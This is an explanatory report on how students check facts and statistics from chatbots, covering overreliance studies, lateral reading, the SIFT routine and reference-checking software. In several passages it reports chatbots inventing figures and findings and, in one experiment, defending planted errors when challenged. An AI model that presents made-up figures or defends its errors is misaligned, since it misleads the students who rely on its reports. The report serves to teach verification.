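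The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated database of evidence the most promising approach to automated fact-checking, but warns that the database must cover many topics, stay up to date and handle conflicting sources.

### What is left for the student to check

When a chatbot answers from memory, looking up its references catches many of its faulty claims. In HalluHard's research questions, 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's faulty claims and 37% of GPT-5.2's came with a faulty reference, so a student could have caught these just by looking up each source. With search turned on, the same check would have caught 24% of Claude's faulty claims and 12% of GPT-5.2's. Both models made fewer faulty claims with search, but most of those claims came with a correct reference to a real source.

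A student who uses search can spend less time checking whether a source exists, but has to spend more checking whether it supports the claim. Looking up a title takes seconds, while finding one percentage in a long report and reading the notes under its table can take several minutes. Checking the claim also requires a different skill, because the student has to understand the source well enough to notice that a figure for "pupils in the capital" is not a figure for "teenagers" in general.

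## Whether students notice errors and whether they check

Suppose three students each write that 31% of Norland's teenagers skip breakfast, and all tell their teacher they checked the figure. The first asked the chatbot whether it was sure. The second opened the link, saw "31%" on the page and went back to writing. The third read the survey report and corrected the sentence to cover only pupils aged 15 to 17 at the capital's public schools. If asked in a survey about their habits, all three would say that they check, but someone watching their screens would see only two of them open a source, and only the third student found the error.

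Research often blurs the differences between suspecting that an AI's answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it in the end. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who used AI systems that made mistakes. It separates these three steps, and also separates trying to check from succeeding. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. Most of the evidence is therefore about overreliance, which means accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong. It often doesn't show whether people failed to suspect the error or suspected it and checked badly.

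### What students say about checking

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026). Of these, 94% use generative AI to support assessed work, according to Stephenson and Armstrong's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (2026). That support could be anything from explaining a concept to supplying a statistic, so the figure doesn't show how many students have facts from chatbots to check.

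In a survey by King's College London, 85% of the students who use AI had found problems with its output, but less than half said they regularly check it. According to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content*, the most common problems were factual errors (37%) and hallucinations such as made-up sources or statistics (31%). The 31% can include only students who noticed a hallucination, not those who pasted an invented reference into an essay and never looked it up.

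School pupils may check even less. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025) cites a survey by Sublime and Renna of 395 students aged 13 and over. Only 20% of those aged 13 to 16 revised a chatbot's output, and the share rose with age to at most 50%. But "revise" is ambiguous, because a pupil could reword a chatbot's paragraph to sound more like a 14-year-old without correcting any wrong numbers.

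Terzimehić and colleagues also surveyed 776 people in February 2025, recruiting them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. One of the main reasons people gave for not learning with chatbots was that they didn't trust the chatbots' accuracy. Surveys of chatbot users may therefore miss some of the people who would check chatbots' answers most.

These surveys probably make checking look more common than it is. Students know that teachers want them to check, and the questions don't define checking. A student who looked up two of the 20 figures in an essay, or who asked the chatbot whether it was sure, could honestly claim to check regularly.

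### Who checks, and how

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what people do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked the web pages that 199 adults opened while answering six factual questions with a chatbot's help. The participants came from Prolific and were not a student sample. Their average age was 46, and two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree.

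Each question had four possible answers, and the chatbot's answer was already on the screen, with links. Each participant saw six chatbot answers, three of which were wrong. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. Some participants saw Suriname, which was correct at the time, while others saw French Guiana, which is a French territory and not a country. Participants could write to the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source.

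Yazan and colleagues report that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. But this counts anyone who did so once in six questions, and it counts sending another message to the same chatbot as fact-checking. Stricter definitions give lower figures:

| What participants did not do | On any of the six questions | On a single question |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the chatbot or open any page | 13% | 27–31% |
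| Open any outside page | 28% | 36–38% |
| Open an outside page other than an AI tool | 32% | 44–46% |

So on a typical question, more than a third of the participants looked at nothing outside the chatbot.

Most participants were consistent in whether they checked the chatbot's answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page (one that wasn't another chatbot or an AI summary) for every question, 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so for some questions and not others. Yet 115 said, when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, that they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have used other AI tools selectively, but the gap suggests that people don't describe their own checking very accurately. Some also seem to have understated how much they checked, since only 33 wrote that they always check, compared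 with the 82 who opened a page for every question.

Participants were no more likely to open outside pages to check a wrong answer than a right one, which suggests that they did not sense which answers were wrong. Those with high general trust in chatbots were less likely to open outside pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

People who did open web pages hardly ever used the chatbot's own links, which made up about 1% of the ordinary pages they visited. McVee advises opening the links to see whether they support the answer, but few of these participants did so unprompted, perhaps because the search button was so convenient.

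The experiment probably encouraged more checking than people do at home. Every question came with a search button, and participants knew that a browser extension was recording the pages they opened. Most people who started the survey quit after the introduction, which the researchers attributed to having to install the extension. Those who stayed may therefore have been unusual.

An earlier experiment found a similar split between people who check and people who don't. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults recruited through Prolific eight answers each, four of which came with links to sources. Of these participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them.

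### Checking without finding the error

Kim and colleagues mainly studied which features of an answer lead people to accept it. They asked participants yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong without help, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers used real chatbots to write the answers but presented them as coming from an invented one called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some were a single sentence, and others added an explanation, a list of three sources, or both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the chatbot.

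| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Sources without an explanation raised participants' agreement with right answers and lowered their agreement with wrong ones by ten percentage points. But chatbots that search the web usually give an explanation as well. When participants got both, they accepted 77% of the wrong answers, almost the same share as when they got a one-sentence answer with neither.

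Some of this agreement would have occurred without the chatbot, because most people get these questions wrong. A student whose chatbot confirms a popular misconception might also have believed it already, but a student looking up an unfamiliar percentage usually has no prior answer.

Even opening a source often failed to correct the chatbot's error, although Kim and colleagues had found the sources real, relevant and generally accurate. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened at least one source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of the 13-point difference may exist because more careful people were more likely to open them.

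In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, opening a larger number of ordinary web pages made no detectable difference to accuracy. One reason may be that the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the wrong answer to each question, so a participant who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot's mistake. Yazan and colleagues think many participants took one such page as enough confirmation. A student checking a statistic can have the same problem, since several sites may repeat a misquoted figure without checking it against the survey.

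Yazan and colleagues suggest that people could verify answers with a second AI tool, but their evidence for this is weak. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right. However, a given participant was no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so people who think of consulting a second chatbot may be better at such questions for other reasons.

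Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which Aslett and colleagues asked people to judge news articles. Searching online increased their probability of rating a false or misleading article as true by 18–22%.

Questioning the chatbot more closely also did little to help. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the participant gave the same wrong answer. The participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 attempts, each time to a correct one, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. The sample was tiny, but a student could still come away from a long exchange feeling that a figure had been verified.

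### Students using a faulty chatbot

Few of the people in these experiments were likely to be students, and they answered only short questions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used tasks more like schoolwork in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them a chatbot with planted errors. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: summarizing a 700-word scientific article, planning a trip to Copenhagen, and ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert.

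The chatbot's summary of the article contained 11 errors. For example, it said that sneezing flushes out cells, while the article said particulates. Participants could find these errors by comparing the summary with the article. For the trip, the chatbot made 20 errors, such as giving wrong admission prices, and participants could find these by searching online. If anyone challenged an error, the chatbot defended it.

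The researchers counted how many of these errors remained in each person's work and compared the counts with recordings of their clicks, scrolling and typing. In the article and trip tasks, people who kept few errors tended to read the task page before turning to the chatbot. When planning the trip, they pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. People who kept many errors pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little.

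In the ranking task, participants who relied heavily on the chatbot kept switching back to it, up to three or four times in ten seconds, to copy the position of the next item. Others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves. A few of the heavily reliant participants seemed to hesitate, pausing for a long time and typing and deleting part of a question to the chatbot before accepting what it told them. Liu and colleagues saw this in only nine people, but it fits the difference between suspecting an error and checking for one. These participants may have suspected a problem, but they consulted only the chatbot that had caused it.

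The study only links behaviour with results, so it does not show that reading the task first would make a careless student careful. The researchers designed the tasks so that participants would need the chatbot to finish in time, which must have encouraged some copying. They found the patterns by searching through 154 groups of similar behaviour, so some may not appear in another study.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a field study of university classes, is more reassuring. It analysed 315 conversations in which 182 students used GPT-4 for quiz problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The conversations took place in autumn 2023, during study sessions that other students normally led. The study concluded that reliance was low. Students ignored the chatbot's advice in about 48% of conversations, and nearly half of the students used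 it for only one problem.

But the published counts also show what students did with different kinds of replies:

| ChatGPT's reply | Conversations | Students followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

Students almost always ignored irrelevant replies, which are easy to recognize. They followed wrong advice nearly as often as correct, relevant advice, and the eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. They didn't rely on the advice much overall, but there is little sign that they could tell correct advice from wrong advice.

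The counts are rough, because another language model, GPT-4o, labeled whether each reply was correct and whether the student had followed it. Its labels matched those of human judges in more than 85% of the cases compared. Students who followed wrong advice got the problem right more often (17 of 30 times) than those who followed correct, relevant advice (65 of 131). Either some labels are wrong, or "following" often meant using only part of the advice.

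Students may also rely on chatbots more today, because the students in this study had little experience with ChatGPT and had spent the previous eight weeks working with human peers. In addition, a student can work through a chemistry problem independently but can't work out a statistic, such as how many teenagers skipped breakfast, by reasoning alone.

### Why a wrong figure goes unnoticed

A student who has to ask for a statistic can rarely recognize a wrong one, and a little knowledge may not help. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were less accurate than those who felt less familiar. Few participants felt very familiar with any of the topics, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts. The participants were more like a student who has read two articles about school breakfasts and thinks 38% "sounds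 about right".

Lack of knowledge can't explain everything, though. Three of the chatbot's wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Readers could have found with a rough division, and no outside source, that the share was almost exactly half. Participants still agreed with about 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Checking whether a chatbot's numbers are consistent is a useful first step, but many people evidently don't do it.

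Fluent explanations make errors harder to notice, because a language model can write one for a false answer as easily as for a true one. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. When participants saw an explanation without sources, they rated how well it justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. They therefore couldn't use the quality of the explanation to tell whether the answer was right, yet explanations made them more confident and more likely to agree with the answer.

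Confidence is a poor guide to performance in other settings too. The Decoder, a technology news site, mentions a case study of medical students in its summary of the HEPI survey. Students who relied only on AI, without feedback from people, performed worst but felt most confident.

A citation can make an answer look reliable even when nobody opens it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote that sources made the chatbot's answers more credible. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised their confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although they opened a source only about a quarter of the time. However, the unopened links did not seem to make people accept more errors. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who ignored its sources were right 24% of the time, compared with about 20% when it gave no sources. The danger may be greater with real chatbots, whose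 links often don't support the claim, than in the experiment, where the links usually led to good information.

Tone also has some influence. Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and scattered emojis through its answers. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the friendly version more often than with the neutral one. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned its friendliness when they explained how they decided what to trust.

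Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they understood seven terms, including "hallucination" and "large language model". Those who reported knowing more were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more likely to check. Frequent chatbot users tended to know more of the terms, but they also trusted chatbots more, which made them less accurate in those cases. Frequent use therefore does not guarantee good judgement. In *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?*, an Education Week essay written with Sam Wineburg, Ziv (2026) cautions against assuming that students understand AI better than teachers do.

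Checking also takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they didn't. HalluHard's human readers needed five minutes per claim. At that rate, a student with 12 figures in an essay would spend an hour checking them. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Nobody will check all of these claims, so students have to choose, and if they choose the answers that sound wrong, they will miss most of the errors that matter.

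Chatbot makers and schools often give a general warning that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one of the studies they reviewed, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took as much of its diagnostic advice as those who saw no warning. In another, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they read.

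More specific information looks more promising. In one experiment, people caught more errors and relied on an AI system more appropriately when they had a description of where it tended to fail. A description for students might single out percentages and references, so that they check every one, including those that look right. Blanchard and colleagues note that none of the studies compared different kinds of content, so it isn't clear whether people are already warier of a number or a citation than of the sentences around it.

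## How to trace a statistic to its source

Checking every figure in an essay is tedious, but small risks add up. Suppose an essay contains 12 statistics from a chatbot, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 54%. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 12 figures has a 5% risk of being wrong. A student who properly checks six of them still has a 26% chance of at least one error among the other six. If none are checked, the chance of at least one error in the 12 is 22% with a 2% risk per figure and 72% with a 10% risk.

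The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. If a chatbot took four figures from one outdated report, all four may be wrong. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer essays, with several in each.

### The steps

| Step | Start with | End with | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write out the claim | The chatbot's sentence | A list of its parts | Every part has an entry or a question mark |
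| 2. Identify who could have measured it | The list | One or two likely bodies or kinds of study | It is clear how someone could have counted it |
| 3. Find the original | Their names and the topic | The release or study itself | The document describes how its authors collected the data |
| 4. Locate the figure | The document | The sentence or table, with its notes | The figure turns up, or a search of text and tables finds nothing |
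| 5. Compare | The list and the figure | The parts that match and those that don't | Every part has a verdict |
| 6. Judge the source | The name of the body | What others report about it | Independent pages show who runs it and how far others trust it |
| 7. Decide and record | The results | A sentence kept, corrected or dropped | Another person could repeat the check from the notes |

For "31% of teenagers skip breakfast", the list from step 1 would have question marks beside the place, the exact ages and the meaning of "skip". Marking these gaps helps because readers tend to fill them in without noticing.

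In step 2, the student works out that someone must have questioned teenagers, so the figure probably came from a health institute, a ministry or a university. If the student can't think of any way a figure could have been measured, it may be a guess that someone once printed.

Step 3 often means following more than one link. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class exercise on whether chocolate improves memory. The AI's link led to a news site, which linked to the journal article, whose highlights mentioned flavanols (compounds found in cocoa), not chocolate. A student who stopped at the news site would have missed the difference. If several searches turn up only pages that repeat a figure without citing a source, the student should stop looking and leave the figure out.

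In step 4, it helps to search for several forms of the number, such as "31", "nearly a third" and "three in ten". A scanned table may not be searchable, so the student may have to find it through the contents page.

*NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a competition for programs that compare claims with the papers they cite. Students could borrow its four verdicts for step 5: the paper supports the claim, supports only a weaker version of it, covers the same topic without providing the evidence, or is irrelevant. The Norland survey supports a weaker version because it covers only some of the country's teenagers, so the student can correct the sentence and keep it.

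The record for step 7 can be short: the link, the page or table number, the date, the original wording and any change the student made.

### A real paper without the number

In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a research paper, and the summary credited the paper with proving that poetry improves memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes what it actually contains:

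| Part | Claude's summary | The paper |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2018 |
| Subject | Memory | What people knew and thought about environmental change |
| Evidence | A measured gain | Poems that two community groups wrote in workshops |
| Figure | 27% | None |

Opening the paper would have exposed the error. A search for "memory" would have turned up no such finding, and the study analyses the content of poems, so it contains no percentage gain. Looking up the title or the DOI would not have been enough, because the paper is real and appeared in the journal *Climate Risk Management*.

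A student could still check whether someone else had measured a 27% gain. Measuring it would require an experiment with memory tests, so the student could search psychology journals for one. If the search found no such experiment, the student would have to remove the claim.

Illingworth spotted the mistake only because the paper was familiar, and says that a figure like 27% makes a sentence seem as if someone has checked it. In Illingworth's own use, chatbots now rarely invent references, and the usual problem is a summary that claims more than its source, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. Illingworth cites a 2025 study in which three models' summaries of medical articles were nearly five times more likely than experts' summaries to contain broad generalizations.

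To make checking easier, Illingworth has the chatbot give the title, author, year and link for every number, quote the exact sentence that supports it, and mark anything it can't source. The student can then search the document for the quotation. The quotation alone isn't evidence, since a chatbot can invent one as easily as a figure. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking one figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten.

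### An official figure that changed

A figure can also fail to match because the agency that published it has revised it. Suppose a student writing in December 2026 gets this sentence from a chatbot: "The US economy added 60,000 jobs in September." It names no source, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a government agency, surveys American employers every month and publishes the change in the number of jobs. The search therefore leads to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026) for November, which came out on 4 December. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), a page that collects the agency's figures, sets the old and new estimates side by side:

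| Jobs added | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before 4 December | 60,000 | 165,000 |
| Estimate of 4 December | 3,000 | 144,000 |
| Change | 57,000 fewer | 21,000 fewer |

So the chatbot's number was the official one until 4 December. The agency revises its estimates partly because some employers respond late. The student could write, "US employers added 3,000 jobs in September 2026, according to the estimate published on 4 December." The date belongs in the sentence because the estimate may change again. An essay about what policymakers knew in November should keep the 60,000 figure and explain that it was an earlier estimate.

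Definitions cause other mismatches. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because people had left the labour force, which counts only those who have a job or are looking for one. If 41 of 1,000 people in the labour force are unemployed, the rate is 4.1%. If one of the 41 gives up looking, 40 of 999 are unemployed and the rate is 4.0%, although nobody has found work. A chatbot could report the rate correctly but wrongly attribute the fall to strong hiring.

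Two reports on British unemployment from 17 November 2026 also give different rates. EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) gives the Office for National Statistics' rate for those three months. *英国10月失业率为4.46%，前值4.4%* (2026), a one-line item in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, gives 4.46% for October. The periods differ, and the definitions probably do too. The Office also publishes a monthly count of people who claim unemployment-related benefits, and the newspaper's previous item was about those claims. But the 4.46% item doesn't define the rate, so a student who can't trace it further should use the 4.6%. The Office also cautioned that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain, so one fall to 4.6% is weak evidence of a trend.

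### Lateral reading

A national statistical office needs little vetting, but a student may trace a figure to an institute they have never heard of. The institute's own website is a poor guide to its reliability. The student can instead use lateral reading, which means leaving the site after a quick look and opening new browser tabs to see what others have written about the institute.

The term comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), which compared how ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged websites. In one task, they judged articles about bullying from two American medical organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians was a splinter group of at most about 500 members, founded in protest at the Academy's support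 for adoption by same-sex couples.

The researchers gave two points for a correct and specific judgement of each site, one for a vague judgement and none for a wrong one. On the College's site, the fact-checkers averaged 2.0, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most students judged the College's site more reliable, while every fact-checker chose the Academy's.

One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for the organization's name, read its Wikipedia entry and found links to news coverage. He returned to the article after 80 seconds, knowing who had published it. Many of the others stayed on the site and relied on its official-looking logo and domain name.

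The groups were small, and fact-checkers do this for a living, so the study shows what skilled people do but not whether a lesson can teach it, which separate trials have tested. To check the Norland Health Institute, the student would search for its name, perhaps with the word "funding". If a cereal company paid for the survey, the 31% might still be right, but the student should look more closely at the wording of its questions.

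Lateral reading can show whether an institute deserves trust, but students still have to open the report to check that the institute published the 31%.

### SIFT and what chatbots change

Mike Caulfield, an American digital literacy specialist, built lateral reading into a short routine for students. The routine, set out in *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019), has four moves: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace a claim, quotation or image back to where it first appeared. According to *SIFT*, a history of the method, Caulfield meant the routine to replace checklists such as the CRAAP test, which have students examine a single source in depth.

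Students use "Stop" at two points. Before reading, they ask whether they know the source. If they get lost in a long check, they stop again and recall what they needed to find out. A quick look at the publisher may be enough for someone who only wants to share an article. Caulfield recommends tracing individual claims for deeper research, which includes any essay that relies on the figure.

With a chatbot's answer, there is no author or website to investigate. In Caulfield, in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, the comparison is with questioning a mail carrier about the contents of an anonymous flyer: the carrier only delivered it. Caulfield now suggests starting with the claim every time, and has drafted new moves:

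| Letter | In 2019 | In the draft for AI |
|---|---|---|
| S | Stop and ask whether the source is familiar | Stop and put the claim into the chatbot |
| I | Investigate the source | Investigate the evidence, by asking for evidence on both sides |
| F | Find better coverage | Find better sources, by asking for the kind needed |
| T | Trace to the original context | Track it down, by opening the cited pages and checking them |

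Caulfield had not yet tested the draft in classrooms, and it builds partly on work that Google paid for. The first three moves take place inside the chatbot, so they help a student find material but don't verify it. The student verifies it in the last move, which Caulfield sums up as "Get out of the LLM to check the LLM" (LLM means large language model).

A chatbot can still save time when a student uses it to find sources. In *Look before you leap*, Caulfield recommends asking for a table of suitable sources, such as statements by medical associations, before opening any links. A student could ask for official surveys of pupils' eating habits in Norland and skip the cereal makers' blogs. If the chatbot describes a source as respected, the student would still need to check that.

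In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield describes asking Google's AI search about bowling alleys. The answer was that one busy Saturday can bring in about $60,000, more than a league pays in a year, and many of its links went to Reddit. Caulfield would leave the figure unchecked if merely curious, but would trace it before relying on it.

### Checks that fail

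Caulfield reports in *The End(s) of Argument* that asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" did badly as a follow-up in a very small test. Asking where the figure came from is more useful, provided the student then opens the source.

The AI summary at the top of a search page fails for a similar reason, since a language model writes it too, perhaps from the same pages the chatbot used. In *How Should Students Fact-Check AI?*, Ross (2026) tells students to go past the summary to the original source. Ross compiled this advice by questioning five AI products and was struck by how much they agreed. The advice is sound, but agreement between chatbots isn't strong evidence for it.

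Students can also mistake copies for independent sources. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures. Rainey gives the same total, and Money Tracker Daily lists two revisions that add up to it. All three pages' numbers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they represent only one measurement. Their agreement shows that the pages copied the number correctly, but if the agency had made a mistake, all three would repeat it. An independent source would be a separate count, such as one by a payroll company, and it would rarely give exactly the same number.

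Illingworth's paper would have passed a check that only confirmed a paper exists. This is the most tempting of these shortcuts because it feels like research.

### Software that checks references

Several free programs can look up a whole list of references at once. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, explains how one of them works. It searches for the reference in Crossref, a register of more than 140 million works with DOIs. If it finds nothing, or only a doubtful match, it tries two other databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It then measures how closely the title resembles the best match:

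similarity = 1 − (number of single-letter edits) ÷ (length of the longer title)

A program that compares the spelling of titles can rate two studies of different populations as a close match. For example, two imaginary papers could be titled "Breakfast Habits of Schoolboys" and "Breakfast Habits of Schoolgirls". The longer title has 28 letters without spaces, and changing "boys" to "girls" takes four edits, so the similarity is 1 − 4/28, or 86%.

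CheckIfExist also compares author names, which helps with garbled references. When the title matches well but the authors don't, it lowers the title score by half the number of points the author score falls short of 100. A reference with a perfect title and one correct author out of four would score 100 − 0.5 × (100 − 25) = 62.5, before further penalties for the invented names.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested CheckIfExist and four other programs on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 had a problem, such as a wrong title or a DOI that didn't work, and 71 were sound.

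| Program | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

RefChecker caught almost all the faulty references but also flagged half of the sound ones. If a student had 20 references and one was bad, it would probably flag that one and about ten good ones. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its warnings were useless in this test. The references came from only three documents, and 26 of the 33 problems were in one of them, so the percentages could be quite different for other essays.

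Many false alarms come from the programs misreading PDFs or from gaps in the databases. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches only three collections, which mainly cover computing, physics and mathematics, so it would be little use for an essay on school breakfasts. Scholarly databases also often lack government reports, the source of many statistics. The databases contain errors as well. *Testing Our Foundations* found that the most common problem in its checks was an apparent mismatch between a reference as printed and the publisher's data about it. In a test of his own lookup system, Naser had a second model search the web for 75 references the system had marked as hallucinated, and eight turned out to be real.

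Students should search by hand for any flagged title. When a title isn't flagged, a similar work probably exists, but it may not be the one cited.

Publisher and database records are more dependable than chatbots for correcting a reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search to write full references for 931 real papers, given each paper's title and author names. The models got every detail right in 50.9% of the references, and in 78.3% after revising them against records fetched from publishers and databases. Once students have found the right paper, they should copy its details from the publisher's page instead of having a chatbot write the reference.

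None of these lookups shows whether the paper supports the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) separates that question from ordinary fact-checking, because a claim can be true even if its cited source contains no evidence for it. Some newer programs compare claims with the text of their sources. *GANDR* (2026) describes one for legal answers. Two people checked a sample of its verdicts. The program flagged 87.5% of the claims they considered doubtful, and they agreed with 80% of its flags. But its exact verdict, such as "partly supported" or "wrong source", matched theirs only 45.8% of the time. The sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, so the rates could differ in ordinary use.

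*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) concludes that no single automated verdict on a citation can be trusted, and proposes using citation-checking programs to pick out citations for closer review. A student short of time could use one to decide which sources to open first.

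## How teachers require verification, and what support students get

Teachers who want students to verify a chatbot's facts usually see only the finished essay, where a checked figure looks the same as an unchecked one. They therefore ask for other evidence of checking, but students can often produce it without checking anything.

| Form of the rule | What the teacher can see | Main cost | How a student can comply without checking |
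|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of AI use | What the student admits to using AI for | A few minutes | Sign it and check nothing |
| Source log | The page said to confirm each figure | Several minutes per figure | Paste in the chatbot's links unopened |
| Two-source rule | Two pages that give the figure | A second search | Cite two pages that copied the same report |
| Annotated bibliography | A note on what each source contains | Time to read and to mark | Have a chatbot write the notes |
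| Oral defence | Whether the student can discuss the sources | Teacher time with every student | Learn the chatbot's summaries |
| Ban on citing the chatbot | A reference to an original work | A search for the original | Copy the reference from the chatbot |

### Statements of AI use

Bate (2026), in *What my students taught me about AI*, a *New Statesman* essay from March, describes a humanities course at Arizona State University. Students had to end each of four main assignments with one of five statements:

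1. They had not used AI.
2. They had used AI for research but not for writing.
3. They had written a draft and edited it with AI's help.
4. They had edited a draft that AI wrote.
5. AI had done all the work.

Students who left out the statement lost marks. Bate told the class beforehand that the first two answers would be very welcome and the fifth would make their teacher furious.

Bate reports that almost all the statements were honest, but doesn't explain how anyone could tell. Students who know which answers please the teacher have a reason to choose them. The second option matters most for statistics, because it covers anyone who got figures from a chatbot. Bate told those students to check for hallucinations, but the statement doesn't record whether they did, so a student could truthfully choose it and hand in 12 unchecked figures.

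Bate had learned from a question about Wagner that ChatGPT's answers need checking. ChatGPT dated the first recording of Wagner's "magic fire music" to February 1889, with Richard Strauss conducting the Leipzig Gewandhaus Orchestra. A quick check showed that it had made this up.

The fill-in statement on the course page *AI policy* is more detailed. Students name the AI system, list their prompts and explain how they used the output, but the form has no blank for how they checked it. Adding the line "I confirmed these figures on these pages" would turn the form into a short source log.

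British exam boards have made such statements more formal. Pearson's *Updated non-examination assessment authentication sheets for all English qualifications* (2026) announced new coursework forms with an AI declaration, which both student and teacher must sign. For the GCSE English spoken presentation, students must now give their teacher written details of their sources beforehand. The teacher must see these before signing, but the school doesn't have to send them to Pearson, so any check on them depends on the teacher.

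A statement can also count against a student later. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints about universities in England and Wales, describes such a case in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). A student left AI off the declaration form for a dissertation, then admitted in an oral examination to using it. The university gave a mark of zero, and the OIA did not uphold the student's complaint.

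### Source logs and second sources

Victoria Shanghai Academy, a Hong Kong school that teaches the International Baccalaureate (IB), requires a log of AI use with every major assignment. According to the school's *AI Guidance for Students*, each entry gives the date, the tool, the prompt, a link to the session and how the student used the reply. The last column is for verification and reflection.

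In a sample entry, a student asks the chatbot Perplexity about Freud's views on dreaming, follows its links to Freud's papers and finds the language hard. Under verification, the student reports watching a YouTube video and reading a textbook extract. That is a sensible way to understand Freud, but a teacher couldn't repeat the check because the entry doesn't name the video or the textbook, or say which claim they confirmed.

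For statistics, a log is more useful with a row for each figure. An entry for the invented Norland survey might look like this:

| Chatbot's claim | Where the student confirmed it | Wording in the source | Change to the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
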